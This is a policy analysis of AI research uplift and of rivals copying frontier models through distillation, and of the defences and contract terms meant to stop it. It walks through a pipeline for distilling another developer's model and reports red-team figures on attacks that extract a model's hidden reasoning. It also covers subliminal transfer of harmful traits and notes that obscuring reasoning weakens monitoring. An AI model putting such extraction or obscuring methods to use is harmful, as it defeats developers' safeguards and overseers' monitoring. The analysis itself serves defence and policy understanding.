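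More importantly for spillover, the METR estimate includes internal models that Anthropic hasn't released to customers. In an informal poll in October, staff who used the best of these said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats such answers as very weak evidence, but the comparison suggests that staff see a large gap between the internal model and the one on sale. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models can still argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in pace.

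Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, is an example. It is a variant of an internal model called Model 3, and METR had tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. The speed-up of 1.9 that METR reported is for the later Model 4, so a rival that bought Mythos 5.2 would not have been buying that speed-up. Anthropic again decided that the threshold had not been crossed. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that no one could say this with confidence a few days after METR's report.

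### What a better model adds to the one a rival already has

Suppose that half of a rival's research is coding and that its own model already makes coding twice as fast. By the simple formula, its researchers are 1/(0.5 + 0.25) = 1.33 times as fast as they would be without AI. The cautious developer's better model makes coding 2.5 times as fast, which would make them 1/(0.5 + 0.2) = 1.43 times as fast as without AI. Access therefore makes the rival only about 7 per cent faster than it already is (1.43/1.33 = 1.07), even though the developer could truthfully advertise the model as making researchers 43 per cent faster than they would be without AI.

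If the rival in the safety-margin example is already using its own model during its 30 months, access to the better model brings its arrival forward to month 28. The safety work ends at month 24, so the margin is +4 months with access and +6 without it. Withholding the better model therefore adds two months to the margin. When the rival had no other model, withholding added ten months, because access would have left a margin of −4.

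If 30 months is instead the time the rival would need with no AI at all, the result is worse. The rival arrives after 22.5 months with its own model and after 21 months with the better one. Withholding the better model therefore delays the rival by six weeks, but the safety work is late either way.

The 7 per cent comes from invented speed-ups. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) comes closest to a real measurement. METR had suggested fixed tasks in February as one way around the selection problem. In this pilot, all participants worked on speeding up the same script, which fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

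If a rival spends half its time on work like this, and its best alternative to Fable 5 is about as good as Opus 4.6, access to Fable 5 would make the rival 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1.8) = 1.29 times as fast. The rival would arrive after 23.3 months, and the margin would be −0.7 months.

A gain of 1.29 is probably too high for a leading rival. The pilot covered only one task, which had a clear score, and AI helps most on tasks of that kind. Without access to the better model, a company such as OpenAI could also use something newer than Opus 4.6. For a developer that depends on older or weaker models, 1.29 may be about right or even too low.

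*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to relate the gain to the capability gap between two models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on Epoch AI's capability index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when studies hadn't established that AI made engineers any faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold speed-up. That is about 9 per cent per point, compounded over 16 points (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, but also that each point is becoming more valuable.

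They compare the 9 per cent with a threshold of 15 per cent. Above that threshold, they calculate, AI progress would keep accelerating even if developers stopped adding people and chips, because each better model would speed up work on the next enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Small gaps between developers could then become large. A restriction that gains weeks today might gain much more, because the restricted model would keep getting further ahead of the rival's own.

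### Whether computing power limits rivals more than labour

The exponent of 0.55 that Kwa uses to get from researchers' speed to a laboratory's speed comes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In Greenblatt's full formula, a laboratory's research speed is proportional to

(researcher uplift)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45.

With compute unchanged, a 7 per cent gain for each researcher becomes a 4 per cent gain for the laboratory. These are the margins in the example, assuming that the rival's 30 months already include its own model:

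| Gain for each of the rival's researchers | Margin if the laboratory gains as much | Margin if compute limits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (access withheld) | +6 | +6 |
| 1.07 (coding 2.5 times as fast instead of 2) | +4.0 | +4.9 |
| 1.29 (METR's pilot result on half the work) | −0.7 | +2.1 |
| 1.5 (the original assumption) | −4 | 0 |

Extra chips can easily matter more than a better model. By the same formula, a 7 per cent gain for researchers is worth about as much as 9 per cent more compute. Kwa estimates that compute grows threefold a year, so a rival whose compute grows at that rate gets the same benefit from about one month of buying chips.

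OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30 per cent of their team's compute and 40 per cent of its staff. If both are right, losing 30 per cent of the compute would be about as bad as losing 40 per cent of the staff, so compute is somewhat scarcer than labour at OpenAI. Greenblatt's formula, by contrast, gives labour slightly more weight. Applied to these answers, it implies that the agents make a team only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast, well below the METR estimate for Anthropic. The answers are opinions about a hypothetical trade, though, and OpenAI has far more chips than most rivals.

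Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. They don't know to what extent better researchers, human or AI, can make up for missing experiments, and the one study they cite that tried to measure this was inconclusive. If better researchers can't make up for them at all, a rival that has already run out of chips gains nothing from a better agent, and the formula's 0.55 is far too high.

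METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration. This shows that AI can speed up a company without its compute growing faster, but Anthropic's compute was large and still growing, so we can't infer what would happen at a company with few chips. METR also saw no sign that a lack of compute, data or ideas would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that forecast.

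Small rivals may have a further disadvantage, because many improvements in training methods have worked best on large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that methods for the main stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at a small one. They illustrate the extreme case with

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A the quality of the methods and T the compute for training. If A and T are both 10, C is 100. Doubling A alone leaves it at 100, because the rival can't use the better methods without more chips. Doubling both raises it to 400. In a world like this, an agent that finds better training methods helps a large laboratory and does almost nothing for a small one until it buys more compute.

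### Which rivals gain most

A well-funded laboratory with its own leading model probably gains least from each hour of use. At 9 per cent per researcher for each index point, a laboratory one point behind would gain perhaps 5 per cent overall once compute is taken into account. If its own unreleased model is better than anything on sale, the gain may be close to zero. It could still use a competitor's model for particular tasks, since agents' success varies so much from one task to another.

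Poorer developers have more to gain per researcher, because the models they could otherwise use are worse. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, scored about 10 points above the company's open model, gpt-oss-120b. By the same arithmetic, a researcher who moved from the open model to GPT-5 would work about 2.4 times as fast, though nobody has tested the arithmetic over so wide a gap. But a poorer developer may not be able to pay for much use. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, up 62 per cent from September. Over 250 working days that is $600,000 per person, not counting chips for experiments.

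The rival with the most to gain is therefore one with plenty of money and chips but a weaker model of its own. It can afford heavy use, it can test what the agents suggest, and it loses a lot if it has to go back to its own model. xAI received a failing safety grade, but it doesn't clearly fit this description because its model was close to the leaders in the March chat rankings.

These comparisons go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. A rival that was one point behind when a developer decided to sell access may be several points behind, or ahead, by the time its gain is measured.

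There is more direct evidence about open-source projects than about other groups, because both the METR trials and the GitHub study looked at open-source developers, although most of them weren't building AI models. Demirer and colleagues found that less active developers increased their coding the most, so agents may bring in useful work from people who previously contributed little. The few experienced volunteers who review that work have no more time than before, which fits the modest rise in releases. A project that maintains a training library can publish its improvements without many chips, but one that wants to train a leading model from scratch still needs somebody to pay for the compute.

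## What rivals can copy by training on a model's outputs, and how far this can be prevented

A rival that loses access to a better model can fall back on its own. It can also improve its own model by distillation, which means training it on the better model's outputs.

A rival whose own model makes coding twice as fast would arrive after 30 months. With a better model that makes coding 2.5 times as fast, it would arrive after 28 months, so withholding the better model delays it by two months. If the rival can train a student on the better model's outputs, and the student makes coding 2.25 times as fast, the rival would arrive after 28.9 months, and withholding the better model would delay it by less than one month.

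Copying can also replace research. Suppose training on the teacher's outputs gives the rival's model a skill that the rival's staff would have needed three months to learn how to train. The rival's 30 months then become 27, even if its staff work no faster. But imitation tends to bring a student model close to its teacher but not past it, so it helps a rival that is behind more than one that is already level.

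### How a student learns from a teacher

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that a developer can target specific skills by choosing what to ask a model and how often. For example, a rival that wants its own model to get better at repairing the code that trains other models could gather several hundred thousand broken scripts with their error messages, send each one to the model it is copying, and store the replies for training.

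Next, the rival filters the replies. It can run each repaired script and keep only those that work, or check each mathematics answer against the known solution and keep only those that match. The student model therefore trains on answers with fewer errors than the teacher's usual output.

The third step is fine-tuning. The rival starts with a model that has already learned from a large amount of ordinary text, shows it a prompt, and adjusts its parameters so that the teacher's reply becomes more probable. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, a paper on protecting models from copying, describe this as minimising a loss that adds up over the *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in the reply:

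loss = −Σ log p(token),

where p is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, while one at 0.9 adds only 0.1.

Finally, the rival can use reinforcement learning. The student model tries new problems by itself, a program or another model scores its attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The teacher model can also help by writing problems or grading answers. Because the student learns from scores as well as examples, it can in principle surpass its teacher on tasks where the results can be checked.

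### Why probabilities and reasoning are worth more than answers

A developer that distils its own model can use more than text. Before writing each token, a model gives a probability to every token it might write next. After "The error is in the data", a teacher might give 70 per cent to "loader", 20 per cent to "type" and 10 per cent to "path". A student that learns from these probabilities sees all three at once:

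loss = −Σ Σ q(v) log p(v),

where q(v) is the teacher's probability for a possible token v, p(v) is the student's, and the sums run over all possible tokens at every position. A student that learns from text alone sees only the one word the teacher happened to pick. To find out that "type" had a probability of 20 per cent, give or take 8 points, it would need about 100 replies to the same prompt.

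According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers who covertly copy a rival's model usually get only the text it produces, while those distilling their own model can also use its output probabilities and other internal data. Covert copiers therefore need more examples to learn the same amount.

Reasoning traces make up for some of this. If a script fails and the teacher's final answer is "reduce the learning rate to 0.0003", the student learns the fix for one script. The trace might show that the teacher suspected three causes, ruled out two with a quick test and corrected a mistake. Each of those steps is easier to learn than the jump from error message to solution, and the student can use them on other scripts. In a post quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic calls transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable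 kind of data for distillation.

### From copied style to copied ability

Early attempts at copying were less successful than they looked. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the fine-tuned models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and ability, fine-tuning closed little of the gap between the base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that were common in the training data. The fine-tuned models sounded confident and well organised, like ChatGPT, but got more facts wrong. Starting from a stronger base model helped much more than training on more of ChatGPT's answers.

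DeepSeek got much better results in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. It fine-tuned several open models from Alibaba and Meta on 800,000 examples, most of them produced by R1. About 600,000 of the examples included reasoning. One of the fine-tuned models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6 per cent on a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. DeepSeek also trained a base model of the same size with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of R1's outputs, and that model scored only 47 per cent.

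The two results are compatible. DeepSeek had stronger base models, full reasoning traces and problems with checkable answers, all of which make copying more effective. It was also copying its own model, so nobody was trying to stop it. A rival with a good base model therefore gains more real ability from copied outputs than one without. A rival that lacks one can start from an open-weight model, as DeepSeek's student models did.

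### OpenAI's comparison of full reasoning with summaries

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026) describes an experiment on how much a copier loses when it sees only a summary of a model's reasoning.

The teacher was a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, working on coding and defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI trained two students from the same pretrained model. One learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool use that a customer would normally see. The other learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces. OpenAI then gave both students light reinforcement learning and tested them on two cybersecurity benchmarks. One, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as the programs inside web browsers.

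The scores are percentages from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). The token limit is the most the student could write while working on a problem, measured by OpenAI's weighted token count.

| Test | Stage | Token limit | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | about 520,000 | 13.9 | 20.3 |
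| ExploitBench | After | about 520,000 | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| ExploitBench | After | about 16,000 | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | about 520,000 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | about 520,000 | 30.6 | 38.4 |

At the highest limit, the student that saw only summaries scored 73 per cent as high on ExploitBench, and 80 per cent as high on SEC-bench Pro, as the student that saw the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning therefore gave useful but far from complete protection against copying.

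When the token limit was lower, the student trained on summaries did better than the one trained on full traces, possibly because the full-trace student had picked up its teacher's habit of reasoning at length and ran out of tokens. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* also reports that, after reinforcement learning, the full-trace student was ahead only at the maximum limit. OpenAI still concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of skills, and it plans to repeat the test with other students and training methods.

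Both students learned from the teacher, so the experiment measures what the traces add, not how much a rival gains from copying overall. The score on SEC-bench Pro was 1.5 before reinforcement learning and 30.6 after it, which suggests that imitating visible outputs alone did little and that most of the final score came from the student's own practice. A rival still needs the skill and the chips to run the reinforcement learning. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want its hidden reasoning to look valuable, though it would have had little reason to invent the reversal at low limits.

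### Does skill at AI research transfer?

DeepSeek tested its student models mainly on mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and OpenAI tested its own on cybersecurity. Neither tested whether a student had become better at AI research, so the evidence on that question is indirect.

Much of the help that models give AI researchers is coding and running experiments, and copiers seem to want these same skills. In OpenAI's experiment, the students learned from defensive security work and were tested on offensive ability, and the results also suggest that skills carry over to related tasks. If so, ordinary software engineering work can probably teach a student to write training code. A developer that refuses only AI research requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, would then leave copiers with plenty of useful material.

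Research judgement is probably harder to copy, because a rival can't easily filter the training examples for it. A rival can check automatically whether a repaired script runs, but has no quick way to check whether an experiment was worth doing. The teacher model may also have little judgement to copy. When Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents open research questions, human graders rejected both of the resulting papers. A student model trained on transcripts like those would learn to do the engineering well but to pick unambitious tests.

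Examples of whole research projects are also expensive, whereas short coding exchanges cost cents. Each agent in that study used a little under $1,500 in model fees. At $1,500 per project, 10,000 projects would cost $15 million, not counting the chips for the experiments.

A rival can probably copy much of what makes a current model useful for research, because most of that is engineering. As models get better at choosing experiments, that skill, which is harder to copy, may become more valuable than their help with engineering.

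### Do safeguards transfer?

Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum worry that a model trained on another model's outputs will lack the original's safeguards. Training on outputs can't reproduce a safeguard that is separate from the original model, such as a classifier on the developer's computers that blocks requests about biological weapons. The original's own refusals do appear in its outputs, but mostly in response to dangerous requests, and a rival that wants better code has little reason to collect those responses.

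Models can pass some traits to other models through training data that shows no sign of them, which researchers call subliminal learning. SoylentNews' *Subliminal Learning* describes an experiment in which researchers gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write only lists of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. Harmful tendencies passed to students too, even after the researchers filtered out suspicious data. But the effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same base model. A rival's student normally starts from a different one, so it should not inherit the teacher's hidden tendencies, good or bad, in this way. It could still learn bad habits that are visible in the text, such as cheating on a test to get a better score.

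A rival can also add its own safety training to a copied model. If the model goes on sale with weak safeguards, that is partly because its developer chose not to add stronger ones. The loss of safeguards is therefore due more to the developer than to distillation itself, and it matters most with the careless rivals on whom the spillover argument depends.

In one recent case, Anthropic says that the Chinese developer Zhipu, also called Z.ai, extracted cybersecurity skills from American models to build GLM-5.3, which a US government testing centre rated the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far. The rating does not measure how much of that ability came from copying. Z.ai did not immediately reply to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

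### The alleged campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives these figures:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
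| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid politically censored topics |

The more than 16 million exchanges came from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 each. MiniMax was responsible for about four-fifths of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If this account is accurate, a copier can start learning from a release almost as soon as paying customers can use it.

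OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a smaller episode. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users that tried to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. It later linked more than 15,000 users to similar activity and says it had stopped all of it by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI did not publish how many of the 16,000 attempts succeeded.

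The most serious allegation came in October, when The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. It named Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and a version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash launched on 17 October, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models*. OpenAI had released Astra in September. If the report is right, a rival's product had some of Astra's skills within seven weeks of Astra's release.

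### What outsiders have been able to check

The accused companies have said little. Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about Astra. The Chinese government has rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

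Anthropic says it identified each company "with high confidence" from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, matching observations by other firms. It traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek and compared others with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. These details are specific enough to be credible, but outsiders can't inspect the logs. OpenAI attributed only a core part of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot, and said it didn't know whether everyone involved belonged to one group. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

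The Astra story comes mostly from anonymous sources. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data that would confirm it.

Three American security agencies have made similar accusations in a joint advisory. It names six companies and dates the start of DeepSeek's activity to late 2024 or earlier, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The agencies may have evidence that the AI companies lack, but they may depend partly on what those companies tell them.

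A group of academic and industry researchers looked for traces of copying in how models reason. For each of 90 questions, they gave several open-weight models the first few words of a closed model's reasoning and compared how the models continued. For certain prompts, Kimi K3's reasoning was strikingly similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, showed no such similarity to Claude Opus. The researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation", according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*. Similar reasoning could also come from shared training data, including AI-written text already on the internet.

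Some Chinese developers have probably collected a great deal of output from American models, but how much this improved their own models is much less certain. Companies that sell closed models have an interest in attributing a rival's success to copying. Developers outside China also train on the outputs of other companies' models. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to produce early training data for Inkling.

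### What copying costs

Suppose each of the 16 million exchanges with Claude produced 5,000 tokens of output, at a price of $25 per million tokens. The three companies would have bought

16,000,000 × 5,000 = 80 billion tokens,

which cost $2 million. MiniMax would have paid about $1.6 million of this, Moonshot $425,000 and DeepSeek less than $20,000. At list prices, $2 million would pay for a year of agent use by three or four median OpenAI researchers at the October rate.

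The figure of 5,000 tokens is a guess. Long sessions in which an agent writes and tests code could use ten times as many, which would raise the total to $20 million, and the prompts would add to the cost. But either total is small for a company that trains large models.

Fine-tuning on this much text is cheaper still. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token. A student model that uses 30 billion parameters at a time would need about 1.4 × 10²² calculations for 80 billion tokens. That takes a modern AI chip roughly 10,000 hours, which costs $25,000 at $2.50 an hour. The imitation step therefore needs few chips. Anthropic argues that export controls limit large-scale copying because it requires advanced chips, but this may be true only of training the base model and of the reinforcement learning that follows imitation.

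A rival may get much more for its money by buying the outputs of a competitor's model to train its own than by paying for its researchers to use the competitor's agents. The outputs cost the same whether ten researchers or ten thousand use the resulting model, while the agents have to be paid for every day for each researcher who uses them.

Anthropic's later statements suggest that $2 million understates the demand. By October it had turned away business amounting to trillions of paid tokens, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. At $25 per million tokens, one trillion would cost $25 million. Some of those tokens may have been prompts, which cost less, or may have come from ordinary customers of companies that resell Claude without permission.

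### Hidden reasoning, classifiers and account bans

To limit copying, developers now hide a model's reasoning, train the model to refuse requests for it, and run classifiers that look for attempts to obtain it. They also search for groups of accounts that behave alike and close them all at once. This search can reveal copying that looks innocent one request at a time, such as tens of thousands of variations on a request for a clear explanation, sent from hundreds of accounts.

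OpenAI tested its defences with six AI models acting as attackers, which could see only what an outside customer sees and could change tactics after a failure. These are the average success rates:

| What the attacker tried to obtain | GPT-6 Astra, original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, new defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

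A copier would switch to whichever attack works best, so the relevant measure is the success rate of the best attack available. That rate fell from 54.0 to 0.9 per cent, a 60-fold improvement. The 270-fold drop, from 54.0 to 0.2 per cent, overstates the improvement because it applies only to the attack that worked best before.

Suppose that a rival wants 800,000 reasoning traces, the number of examples in DeepSeek's 2025 training set, and that the success rates apply to single requests. At a success rate of 54.0 per cent, the rival would need about 1.5 million requests, which would cost $185,000 under the same assumptions as before. At 0.9 per cent, it would need 89 million requests, which would cost $11 million. A large company could pay that, but 89 million requests is more than five times the number Anthropic counted from all three companies in February, and would be hard to hide.

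OpenAI made these measurements. The two columns differ in the model as well as in the defences. Human attackers may also find approaches that the six models didn't. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI didn't publish how often the new defences block honest requests. Astra remained on sale, so its users matter too, and OpenAI has begun to apply some of the improvements to it.

Anthropic instead measured how much reasoning copiers obtained from its platform. On 12 October it said that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" was 10 to 100 times lower than before. It also said that its classifiers mistakenly block less than 0.1 per cent of honest requests. Anthropic took this measurement itself as well, and could count only the copying it noticed.

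Even a 99 per cent reduction may leave enough data to be useful. If the 16 million exchanges from February had fallen by 99 per cent, 160,000 would have remained, about as many as in DeepSeek's whole campaign. A 90 per cent reduction would have left 1.6 million, twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's training set for R1's students. Students also tend to learn less from each additional example, so a copier who loses 90 per cent of the data loses much less than 90 per cent of the benefit.

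These defences also protect only the reasoning. Customers pay for the answers, the code and the record of what an agent did, so a developer can't hide those and still have a product. In OpenAI's experiment, a student trained on this visible material alone reached between 73 and 80 per cent of the other student's score.

Account bans also slow collection of the visible material. OpenAI closes or restricts thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. Anthropic says it often acts within two hours of the start of a campaign, but it also reported in February that new accounts replaced the ones it banned, and that a single network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Tom's Hardware reports that some developers have also bought records of conversations that other people held through legitimate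 accounts, and classifiers cannot retrieve those records.

These measures burden honest customers. Some have had to rewrite software that worked with earlier models, and since September Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described the general problem as a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use. Outside safety researchers lose more than most customers, because many of them want to read a model's reasoning to check whether it is planning something that doesn't appear in its answer.

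### Outputs that spoil a student's training

A developer could also let copiers collect what they like but make it bad training material. Li and colleagues retrain the last layer of a teacher, the part that turns its internal calculations into probabilities for the next token. They want the teacher to stay accurate while any student that imitates it does badly, so they choose the layer's parameters to maximise

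teacher's performance − λ × student's performance,

where λ sets how much accuracy the developer would give up to hurt a copier. They can't know which student a copier will train, so they use a few known models as stand-ins and push the teacher's word choices away from what those models would expect. The change applies to the reasoning but not to the final answer.

In one test, with a teacher of 8 billion parameters and a student of 1 billion, the teacher's scores held steady or rose slightly, while the student's collapsed. Another method rewrites the teacher's reasoning after it is produced. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that this lowered students' accuracy by up to 61.3 per cent.

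Both results come from small-scale experiments, and a real copier would adapt to a defence. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as a contest in which the teacher suppresses its most instructive outputs and the student gives extra weight to the most valuable ones it can still get. Students that adapt this way recover much more of the lost ability than students that don't, so tests against a passive student overstate how well a defence works. The paper concludes that strong distillation remains difficult to stop.

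Spoiling a model's reasoning would also make the model harder to monitor for bad behaviour, because monitors rely on following the reasoning and Li and colleagues' method works by making it hard to follow. A developer could keep a clean version for its own staff, but outside researchers would then be reading deliberately misleading text. The leading companies already hide most of their models' reasoning, so to gain much they would have to alter the visible answers and code, which could give paying customers worse work.

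### Copiers move to the least protected provider

Anthropic's defences may have worked partly by driving copiers to other companies' models. Sources cited by IBTimes UK said that Chinese developers turned to OpenAI after Anthropic tightened its protection, because OpenAI's was looser at the time. This claim is as unverified as the rest of the Astra story, but it is plausible, because a developer that can't copy one model loses little by switching to another that is about as good to train on.

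How much one company's defences slow its rivals therefore depends, like marginal uplift, on the gap between its model and the best model that a copier can still reach. Protecting Claude holds back the copier's model if Claude is much better at coding than the alternatives. But if Astra is just as good, Anthropic's 99 per cent reduction protects its business without slowing any rival.

A company may also sell its model through several cloud providers, and the model's protection is then only as good as the weakest seller's. OpenAI has said that it still has to bring the versions its partners host up to the standard of its own service.

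OpenAI shares the signs of a copying campaign with other AI developers, so that an account network banned at one company finds it harder to operate at the next. It also recommends that companies and their partners agree on when to close accounts. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November with much stronger protection, copiers had fewer good options than in October.

A provider that blocks copiers gives up revenue that less strict providers can collect. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives to distill, even if they raise the cost of distillation or make the resulting models worse, and that governments might need to use other tools. Even if every closed model were perfectly protected, a rival could still train on the outputs of the best open-weight models, which show their reasoning in full.

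## What terms of service and the law forbid, and whom they bind

Anyone who opens an account with Anthropic, OpenAI or Google agrees to a contract that limits how they may use the service to build AI models. These limits still apply where technical defences against copying fail, but they slow a careless rival only if it obeys them or fears the consequences of breaking them.

### Training on outputs and using a model as a tool

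Suppose an engineer at a rival company gets a repaired training script from Claude. She could add it to a collection of Claude's replies for distillation, or she could just run it. If she only ran it, Claude would have been a tool for building the rival's model, but that model would not have been trained on Claude's text.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover the API and other business use, forbid customers from using the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models".

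OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals, forbid using "Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". A repaired script is output, and running it to train a model is part of developing that model, so this wording also seems to cover both uses. But it covers only models, so unlike Anthropic's wording, it wouldn't forbid building a rival code editor.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement has nearly the same rule, with two exceptions. Customers may use outputs to train models that mainly classify or organise data, provided they don't sell or distribute those models, and to customise OpenAI's own models through its paid service. A version dated 1 January 2026 has since replaced the May agreement, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' contracts.

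Google began with the broadest ban. Its *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) barred customers from using Google's services to develop any machine-learning model. Google's general terms still forbid using AI-generated content for that purpose, whether or not the model competes with Google's. For professional developers, the April 2025 version of the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* bans only developing competing models.

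| Contract | Customers | What they may not develop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, commercial | Businesses and API users | Competing products or services, including models |
| Anthropic, consumer (October 2025) | Individuals | Competing products or services, "including" any AI model |
| OpenAI, consumer (January 2026) | Individuals | Competing models, with the help of outputs |
| OpenAI, business (May 2025) | Businesses and API users | Competing models, with the help of outputs, apart from the two exceptions |
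| Google, general | Mainly individuals | Any machine-learning model, with the help of AI-generated content |
| Google, Gemini API (April 2025) | Professional developers | Competing models |

These clauses restrict what a customer does with the service, so a competitor can still be a customer. Its staff could, for example, use Claude to write software for booking meeting rooms. The clauses are less clear about general software that the company also needs for training models. In February 2026 Anthropic expected other frontier developers to make substantial use of Claude Opus 4.6. Either it had approved that use or it doesn't regard most of their engineering as building a competing product, and in both cases the contract restricts rivals less than its wording suggests.

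A rival also has reason to be careful about what it sends to another developer's model. A May 2026 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* lets Google use what customers submit to the unpaid service to develop its own machine-learning technology, and lets human reviewers read it. An engineer who pasted her company's training code into that service could give Google more help than she got from it.

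### When ordinary machine-learning work breaks the rules

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) bar users from developing competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning" models. This could cover only models that compete with Claude, or it could treat every model as a competitor. Under the second reading, a student who asks Claude for help building a model that tells cats from dogs for homework has broken the contract.

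Anthropic's published guidance, *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, supports the narrower reading. It permits customers to train specialised tools, such as programs that summarise text or judge whether a comment is positive or negative, and prohibits them from training general chatbots and models for open-ended writing. But it also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models", which is how people normally build the tools it permits.

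For example, a hospital might have Claude label 50,000 patient comments as positive or negative and then train a small model to reproduce the labels. The guidance both allows this, because the result is a sentiment analysis tool, and forbids it, because Claude's labels are the training targets. The hospital would probably be safe, since its tool doesn't compete with Claude and Anthropic has no obvious reason to object.

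Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the same project would clearly be allowed as long as the hospital kept the tool to itself. If the hospital sold the tool to other hospitals, it would lose the exception, and permission would depend on whether the tool competes with anything OpenAI sells. If it had used one of Google's consumer services to write the labels, it would apparently have broken Google's rules even without selling the tool.

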